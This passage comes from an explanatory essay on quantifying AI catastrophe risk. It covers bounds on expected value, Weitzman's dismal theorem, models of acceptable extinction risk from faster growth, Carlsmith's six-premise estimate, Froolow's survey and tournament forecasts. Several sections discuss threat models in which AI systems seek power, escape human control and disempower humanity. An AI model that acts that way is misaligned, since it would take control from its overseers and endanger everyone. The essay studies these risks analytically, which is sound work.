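### Adding an end date or a minimum rate

Nothing physical lasts forever, so an analyst can always stop the sum at some date. The table gives expected duration in years when the average hazard rate is 0.1% per year.

| Uncertainty about the rate | Sum ends after 1 million years | 1 billion years | 100 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| a = 2 | 1,996 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
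| a = 1 | 6,909 | 13,816 | 25,328 |
| a = 0.5 | 43,700 | 1.4 million | 447 million |

At a = 2 the end date is irrelevant, at a = 1 it matters a little, and at a = 0.5 it largely determines the answer. With cubic growth and a = 1, however, the total rises with the cube of the end date, so moving the date from a billion years to 100 trillion years multiplies the total by 10¹⁵. Bostrom based the billion-year figure on how long life on Earth could last, and Tarsney based the 100-trillion-year figure on when the last stars will burn out.

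Conte and Kelly rightly argue that real quantities must have upper bounds, and that an infinite estimate only means the data contain few or no observations near the bound. But if the bound is very far away, almost all of the average can still come from outcomes near it.

A minimum hazard rate also makes the total finite. Ord estimates natural extinction risk at about one in a million per year. Adding that to the uncertain rate in the a = 1 example gives an expected duration of about 6,300 years with no end date. If the minimum were ten times lower, the expected duration would rise only to 8,600 years, but with cubic growth the total would rise about a thousandfold. A civilisation spread over many stars might escape most natural risks, which would weaken the case for any particular minimum.

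A discount rate of ρ has the same mathematical effect as a constant hazard rate of ρ, since both multiply the value of year t by e^(−ρt). Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant background risk can be added to the discount rate. But a minimum hazard rate is a claim about what could kill people, while a discount rate may express a preference for earlier benefits. Even together, they don't keep the expected value finite if value grows exponentially at a rate higher than their sum.

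### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Averaging over an unknown quantity can also make a possible harm infinitely important. Weitzman (2009) called his version of this result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

He compares today with a date about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future. Marginal utility, the good done by one extra unit of consumption, is C^(−η), where η measures the curvature of the utility function. With η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up to add one certain unit to the future:

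price = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

β is a discount factor, and Y is the natural logarithm of C.

If Y follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation s, the price is finite. As losses get larger, their probability falls much faster than their importance grows, so uncertainty multiplies the price by a finite factor, exp(η²s²/2).

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Its true value could be large, and averaging over all the possible values turns the bell curve into a Student t-distribution. The two curves look almost the same near the middle, but in the tail the t-distribution's density shrinks only as a power of the distance from the middle. More observations raise that power, but no finite number of them makes the tail as thin as the bell curve's.

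Marginal utility rises without limit as consumption nears zero. Because it rises exponentially as Y falls, it eventually outgrows any power of the distance. If η = 2 and the density falls as the hundredth power of the distance, going from Y = −10 to Y = −1,000 makes the density 10²⁰⁰ times smaller but marginal utility 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger. Their product keeps growing as Y falls further, so the price is infinite.

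If Y were −1,000, consumption would be about 10⁴³⁴ times lower than today's, and everyone would be dead long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore adds a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives it from λ, the value of a statistical life as a multiple of yearly consumption. With η = 2, D is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100. Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation is presumably much higher, and a λ of 1,000 puts D at 0.1%. Formally, the theorem is that, for any fixed number of observations, the price rises without limit as λ does.

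The minimum makes the price finite but leaves it very sensitive to λ. Before discounting, a 1% chance of falling to the minimum adds 100 to the price if D is 1% of today's consumption, and 10,000 if D is 0.1%. Weitzman says any arbitrary bound has this problem. He thinks only strong prior knowledge that limits total losses really solves it, as when a risk threatens one small part of someone's wealth. Evidence also helps, because for a fixed λ the price approaches its true value as observations accumulate, though a higher λ requires more of them.

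### Objections and a partial defence

The economist William Nordhaus objects to the assumption that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption nears zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that a society with such a utility function would pay $10 trillion to stop a killer asteroid even if the chance of a hit were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

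Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make expected utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, with a smaller k meaning a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite if k + 2 − η > 0. It is finite with η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with η = 3.5 and k = 1. Nordhaus says that expected marginal utility is also finite in the first case, but his own condition for that is k + 1 − η > 0, and here k + 1 − η is exactly zero. Weitzman's tail is fatter than any of these because it applies to the logarithm of consumption.

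The theorem also leaves out policy. If asteroids could cause infinite losses but no policy could prevent the worst ones, those losses wouldn't affect the choice between policies. Nordhaus therefore moves the cut-off outwards and checks whether the best policy settles down. For example, a building code based only on the worst earthquake in a century might require a 100-metre gap from a fault. An optimal policy exists if the best distance settles down as rarer quakes are included, but not if it keeps growing. Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption didn't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply, but records of past economies can't contain an extinction, so they are weak evidence about AI.

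Horowitz and Lange object instead that Weitzman's infinite price applies only to the first tiny unit sent to the future. Once people have sent some amount with certainty, future consumption can't fall below that amount, so the next unit has a finite price. Millner (2013) restates this objection with a proof in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*.

The best transfer can be small. For example, suppose future consumption equals today's, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is zero. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit saved is infinitely valuable, but the best choice is to save only 0.6% of today's consumption.

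Millner replies that this depends on the transfer being certain to arrive. Spending on climate policy changes the odds of catastrophe without guaranteeing anyone a minimum income, and the same is true of research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. In his model, consumption falls as temperature to the power γ, and the probability density of extreme temperatures falls as temperature to the power g. The benefit of a policy is finite only if

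g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With g = 2 and γ = 2, which Millner takes from published models, this requires η to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's later estimate of γ, about 6.7, the limit on η falls to 1.15. Policy can raise g. If enough spending would bring g over the threshold, the best policy spends at least that much, but if no amount would, the infinities remain under every policy.

Millner's defence is partial because he accepts the objection to the utility function. He shows that other standard functions give finite answers that barely depend on the tail, but adds that limits on each person's utility don't guarantee a limit for society. When social welfare combines people with different attitudes to risk, a vanishingly small group of the most risk-averse can make a catastrophe infinitely bad.

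### How much risk faster growth could justify

If the curvature of the utility function is above 1, utility can fall without limit as consumption nears zero, but it can't rise above a maximum however rich people become. That maximum is the limit that matters for the benefits of AI. Log utility, which has a curvature of exactly 1, has no limit in either direction.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023, working paper; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*) examines how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so extinction is a finite loss. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

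People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, that is 10 years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. With log utility, the value of a year of life rises slowly relative to consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years of it. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the current six, so people should never start, even with log utility.

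Jones then treats the risk as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. Here, a singularity means that consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
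| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, today's utility is 6 on Jones's scale and the maximum is 7, so infinite consumption would make each year of life only one-sixth better. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway. Log utility has no maximum, so a singularity would justify any extinction risk below 100%, a result Jones finds unappealing. He told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", which is roughly right for a curvature of 2 or 3 but not for log utility.

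Lower mortality changes the answer because extra years of life aren't subject to the same maximum. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones's effective discount rate includes mortality, so it falls from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even with no extra growth. Part of the gain comes from additional people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, but he also finds large acceptable risks in a model where the number of births is fixed.

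Bounded utility doesn't keep the total finite if the discount rate can approach zero. Jones tries an effective rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The future with AI then has about 11 times as much weight as the future without it, and the acceptable risk for a singularity with halved mortality rises to 91%, even at a curvature of 3. With rates of 0.51% and 0.01%, the acceptable risk would be 98% at a curvature of 2. When lower mortality isn't one of the benefits, caring more about the future instead reduces the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2, because extinction destroys a more valuable future.

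Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people. Many people consider extinction worse, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason: someone who dies can still value what their children will enjoy. Counting this would lower the acceptable risk. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he later asked how much to spend on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

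### Discount rates and faster AI growth

Growiec and Prettner vary the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% and AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. In their model, the economy grows this fast only if AI takes over the main decisions. The table gives the highest acceptable chance that the AI is misaligned and causes immediate extinction.

| Curvature | Discount rate | AI growth of 5% | AI growth of 30% |
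|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 40% | Anything below 100% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 22% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 1 | 3% | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

The total value of the future is finite only if the discount rate is above (1 − η) × growth rate, where η is the curvature. With a curvature of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, the total is finite if growth with AI is below 10% a year. At 10% or more, it is infinite and justifies any risk short of certainty. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the total is infinite with or without AI, so expected value can't rank the two.

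Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. Their figures support this for log utility. But lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08% when curvature is 1.5 and growth is 30%. Utility is bounded at this curvature, so ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the maximum anyway, and a patient society gives more weight to those later years.

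If extinction is certain but delayed, greater patience also lengthens the delay needed for AI to be worth having. With a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, the minimum delay is 118 years at a 5% discount rate, 196 years at 3%, and 3,567 years at 0.2%. Faster growth shortens the delay only slightly, from 228 years at 5% AI growth to 194 years at 40%, with a 3% discount rate.

Their preferred case has a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, which gives the 0.28% in the table. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly has 0.0028%.) They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even with log utility, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

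The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on how good life already is compared with the maximum. The log-utility results imply that consumption starts about 47,000 times above the level at which life has no value. At a curvature of 1.5, this puts people within half a percent of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk to about 16%. Recommending almost no risk therefore requires defending that starting point as well as the curvature.

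### A checklist for bounds

An analyst can check a long-range estimate in three steps:

- Find what makes the average finite. Remove each bound in turn and see whether the total still converges, both for the whole future and for the difference the action makes.
- Ask what justifies the bound. A physical limit, a measured preference and a convenient place to stop a calculation deserve different amounts of trust.
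- Move the bound across its defensible range and recompute the answer.

The table applies these steps to the examples above. The first two rows use a = 1 and an uncertain hazard rate that averages 0.1% per year.

| Bound | Possible justification | Change in the bound | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Earth becomes uninhabitable, or the last stars burn out | 1 billion to 100 trillion years | Expected duration × 1.8; total with cubic growth × 10¹⁵ |
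| Minimum hazard rate | Natural disasters that nobody can escape | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per year | Expected duration × 1.4; total with cubic growth × about 1,000 |
| Discount rate | Background risk, or a preference for earlier benefits | 5% to 0.2% (log utility, 30% growth) | Acceptable risk rises from 34% to 88% |
| Minimum consumption | The level at which people die | 1% to 0.1% of today's | Marginal utility at the minimum × 100 (curvature of 2) |
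| Maximum utility | The value people place on a year of life | 430 to 6 years of consumption | Acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 16% |

If the preferred option changes as the bound varies within its defensible range, the analyst should report which option is preferred at each value, because a single expected value would hide that the result depends on the choice of bound.

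## Combining uncertain steps into one probability of catastrophe

The tests so far have mostly dealt with how much a catastrophe would destroy, more than how likely it is. Greaves and MacAskill set their probability of an AI catastrophe by judgment. Other analysts split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the result can change severalfold depending on how the analyst averages over uncertain steps and whether the steps tend to go wrong together.

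### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that advanced AI systems escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considers make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. Each credence in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

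| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
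| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the premises. Both totals are older than ChatGPT, so they are now useful as an example of the method, not as a current forecast. Setting the first premise to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives 7.9%, and setting the second to 100% as well gives 9.9%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives his more recent view, that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no end date, and he doesn't derive it from the six premises.

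In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah put his own numbers into Carlsmith's model and got a 3% probability of catastrophe, then moved to about 4% after deciding he had set the probability of the fourth premise too low. He raised that probability by about a third if he changed nothing else. Changing all the premises' probabilities at once has a much larger effect. Carlsmith got about 1% from his low-end inputs and about 40% from his high-end ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

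### Three uncertain steps

A smaller example shows how uncertainty about the steps affects the total probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the analyst thinks the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Assume for now that learning the true chance of one step would tell the analyst nothing about the others.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the mean |
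|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 72.9% | 9.11 points |
| 2 | 3/8 | 8.1% | 3.04 points |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.9% | 0.34 points |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.1% | 0.01 points |

The mean risk is 12.5%, and the worst eighth of cases accounts for 73% of it. In half of all cases, the risk is below 1%. Because the steps are independent, the mean is the same as if each of the three steps had a 50% chance (0.5³).

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Here, with each case weighted by its probability, it is 2.7%. Equal proportional cuts lower it equally, so cutting the risk in one case from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect as cutting it in an equally likely case from 90% to 9%, even though the first cut removes only 0.9 percentage points of risk and the second removes 81.

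If the three steps are instead all at 90% or all at 10%, with equal probability, the risk is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the mean rises to 36.5%. The geometric mean is still 2.7%, even though catastrophe has become almost three times as likely.

### Froolow's survey and the 1.6% headline

The health economist Froolow applied this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a prize competition. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps leading from the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a catastrophe caused by an AGI out of human control. Froolow's questions differed slightly from Carlsmith's, had no 2070 deadline and assumed that someone would invent AGI.

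Froolow borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why humans see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplies the six answers to get one synthetic forecast. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. Roughly a third of the synthetic forecasts were below 1%, about half were below 3%, and about 8% were above 35%.

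The headline figure of 1.6% comes from converting each of these forecast probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is about 9.7%.

Froolow argued that people who worry about AI had overestimated the risk because they forgot that one low-probability step pulls down the whole product and no high-probability step can make up for it. A 10% step cuts the total tenfold, while a 100% step leaves it unchanged. This is true of any single forecast, but as the three-step example shows, the effect doesn't lower the arithmetic mean when the steps are independent. In Froolow's data, averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's result. Missing answers probably explain the small difference.

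The 1.6% also depends heavily on extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Very low answers reduce a geometric mean sharply, and a single 0% would have made the result zero, so Froolow changed every 0% to 1%.

### Which average belongs in an expected loss

Several readers objected that the arithmetic mean is the right figure for a bet or an expected loss. Their argument follows from the rule for averaging over possible worlds:

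P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

An insurer that covers 1,000 unrelated ventures, each with a risk drawn from the three-step table, should expect 125 claims. If it set its premiums by the geometric mean, it would prepare for 27 and probably go bankrupt. The same applies to a single venture. A ticket that pays $100 if the venture fails is worth $12.50 on average, so selling it for $2.70 would be a bad bet.

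One reader found a contradiction in Froolow's results. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the total risk. The total therefore can't be 1.6%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

Averaging can mislead in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations, but it is appropriate for AI risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none is no surprise. For AI, each simulated result is already a probability of catastrophe, so averaging the results gives the overall probability of catastrophe.

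The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when several people forecast the same event. It has performed well in comparisons of ways to pool past forecasts, and it limits the influence of one alarmed expert. If nine experts give probabilities near zero and a tenth gives 90%, the arithmetic mean is about 9% however small the other nine numbers are. An analyst can use the geometric mean of odds to pool opinions into one probability for each world, but must still use the arithmetic mean to combine those probabilities across worlds.

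Choosing 1.6% instead of 9.7% divides the expected loss by six. That wouldn't reverse Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bednets, where AI safety led by a factor of 4,000 even on their most cautious count of future lives. It would change the decision in Jones's model, where 10% growth justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9% if utility curvature is 2. The model would favour using the AI at 1.6% and stopping at 9.7%.

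If the size of the loss varies with the risk, the analyst has to multiply risk by loss within each case before averaging. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy ten times as much value in the riskiest eighth of the three-step cases as in the others. Multiplying the arithmetic mean of the risk by the mean loss would then understate the expected loss by a factor of about 3.6.

### What the spread can tell a funder

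Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue, because any single number leaves out the spread of possible risk levels. If the risk is high, people might reasonably give up much of AI's economic benefit to stay safe. If it is low, they might treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. A plan built for a middling risk could suit neither case, so Froolow wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

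Froolow draws a comparison with a house that may have faulty wiring. To put numbers on it, suppose a bad electrician wired one house in five, and those houses have a 50% chance of burning down this year, while the others have a 1% chance. A fire costs $300,000, and rewiring costs $20,000 and reduces the risk to 1%. An owner who knows only the average risk of 10.8% should rewire, for an expected total cost of $23,000. If the owner can look up who did the work, and rewires only if it was the bad electrician, the expected cost falls to $7,000, so the record is worth $16,000. If every house had the same 10.8% risk, the record would be worth nothing.

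So the spread matters if someone can find out which case is true before acting. Froolow suggests that the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The survey data support this only indirectly, in that answers to this question best separate the high synthetic forecasts from the low ones.

A harder problem is that the survey doesn't measure the spread Froolow needs. One respondent might think a step depends on pure luck, with a 50% chance whatever anyone learns. Another might think the chance is either 1% or 99% and have no idea which. Both would write down 50%, though research could help only the second. The respondents' answers differ because their opinions differ, and a chance combination of low answers from six people is not a possible world in which all six are right. Froolow's claim that we more probably than not live in a world with a risk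 below 3% therefore doesn't follow from the survey. The objections don't undermine the weaker claim that a modest average risk can hide very different situations and that it may be worth paying to tell them apart.

### Steps that go wrong together

Carlsmith's method doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because the chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely they are linked. But when estimating each step, the forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and update fully on them.

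In the three-step example, the steps either all have a 90% chance or all have a 10% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the forecaster should become 90% sure of being in the dangerous case, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct 36.5%. A forecaster who forgets to update uses 50% for all three steps and gets 12.5%.

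AI alignment might turn out much harder than expected, which would make dangerous systems more likely, accidents more frequent and recovery more difficult. The probabilities of different steps can also move in opposite directions. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come before very large ones, and if the smaller ones frighten governments into acting, a high chance of early accidents could go with a lower chance of catastrophe. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, and one is at 90% whenever the other is at 10%, the mean risk is 9%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

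Froolow's resampling breaks the links between a respondent's answers because it draws the answer for each step from a random respondent. In one reader's example, one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each step 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%, so the mean is 47%. Drawing each step at random from either person lowers the mean to 2.6%, and 62 of the 64 possible combinations describe a view that neither person holds.

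Froolow found only modest correlations between the answers to most of the questions, and later multiplied each respondent's six answers together as a check. The table compares the results and includes the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk.

| Use of the survey answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn from different people | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own steps multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
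| Overall risk asked for directly | Not reported | 23.2% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. Froolow thought an error of this size tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, but it moves the estimate further from the headline figure. More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that the same average is ten times higher when people judge the whole risk at once than when their own estimates for the steps are multiplied. They may have failed to update on the earlier steps, or their fears may include routes that the six steps don't cover. They may also be bad at one of the two tasks, and the survey can't show which.

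In Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 1% for the whole argument, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives about 0.2%. They may not have updated enough on the earlier premises when estimating the later ones, but the gap could also arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. If three forecasters each give 10% to two of three steps and 90% to the other, and each gives the 90% to a different step, the median for every step is 10%. The product of the medians is then 0.1%, although each forecaster's total is 0.9%.

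### Routes that the steps leave out

Multiplying the steps together covers only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. A system that doesn't meet his definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do fatal damage without seeking power.

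Omitting routes to catastrophe from a model distorts the low end of its distribution most. In the three-step example, adding a separate 2% risk to every case raises the mean only from 12.5% to 14.3%, but it raises the safest case from 0.1% to 2.1% and the geometric mean from 2.7% to 6.6%. A very low total from a model with only one route is therefore weak evidence that the world is safe.

One of the six steps in Froolow's survey is that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. A respondent who thinks such misuse is 90% likely gives this step a probability of 10%, which cuts the calculated risk tenfold. The calculation is correct for catastrophes caused by an out-of-control AI, the only kind the competition asked about. But some of the apparently low-risk worlds are ones in which people use AI to destroy humanity on purpose.

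Other critics think that splitting the risk into steps is misleading. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when he should frame it as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland compares this to the researcher Nate Soares's concern that any one of many causes may be enough to bring about disaster, rather than disaster requiring many steps. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to the commenter.

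The framing matters most for people who avoid extreme probabilities. If a forecaster never gives any step more than 90%, their estimate of catastrophe can't exceed 53% when catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and can't fall below 47% when survival requires six things to go right. Carlsmith tested for this by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that the test is weak because he had grown used to the original six. He also warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

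Neither framing is right for every route to catastrophe. A takeover by one company's AI system may require a chain of failures, but lasting safety may require every company to avoid such a chain. If each of ten companies independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. An analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route and then combine the routes, but both calculations must account for any shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all ten companies use.

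## Judging the small probabilities that forecasters give

The probabilities come from people's judgment, whether an analyst multiplies the probabilities of several steps or asks about the whole risk at once. For extinction they are often below 1%, and nobody has a record of estimating such small probabilities accurately. Two groups of careful forecasters gave median probabilities of AI extinction that differ eightfold, and changing the form of the question lowered the public's median by a factor of 600,000.

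### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI, and Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives the median forecasts.

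| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

FRI counted the second event as extinction. The groups' median probabilities for it differ by a factor of 8 for 2100 but by a factor of 200 for 2030, so they disagree most about the date for which both think the risk is smallest.

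Disagreement within each group was even larger. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at or near zero, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, months of argument changed few people's minds, and those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that their estimates reflected a general view of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI alone were unlikely to change. Readers of the announcement also pointed to how the experts were selected. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about existential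 risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the various risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks.

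### What the resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. AI experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on three language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 9.7%.

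Each of those four results favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is the ratio between the groups' probabilities for that result. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four reflect faster progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

That evidence is about the speed of AI progress, which explains only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The shared assumption therefore narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, which none of the resolved questions tested.

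FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. A person's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimate of long-run risk, so an analyst can't use the results so far to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

### Panels since the tournament

FRI now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

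FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of catastrophic risk, made in May and June 2026, for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work in the rapid one. The median expert's probability that by 2100 AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%.

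A single estimate of the risk requires a probability for each scenario. Assigning 50% to each and ignoring everything in between gives a risk of about 6% by 2100, while assigning 90% to the rapid scenario gives 9.2%. Much of this uncertainty concerns the next few years, which is encouraging because people will soon know how fast AI has progressed.

The 10% figure is an estimate for catastrophe, not extinction. In 2022 the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the same ratio would turn 10% into 2.5%. Estimates that multiply the probability of extinction by the value of a very long future depend on this ratio as much as on the 10% figure, but the ratio can't be worked out from the 2026 questions.

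The two groups nearly agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Their large disagreement in 2022 was therefore about how likely extreme disasters are, not about whether AI is dangerous.

### Percentages and odds

Most surveys ask for a percentage. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%, so they may write 1% for both one in 200 and one in 200 million.

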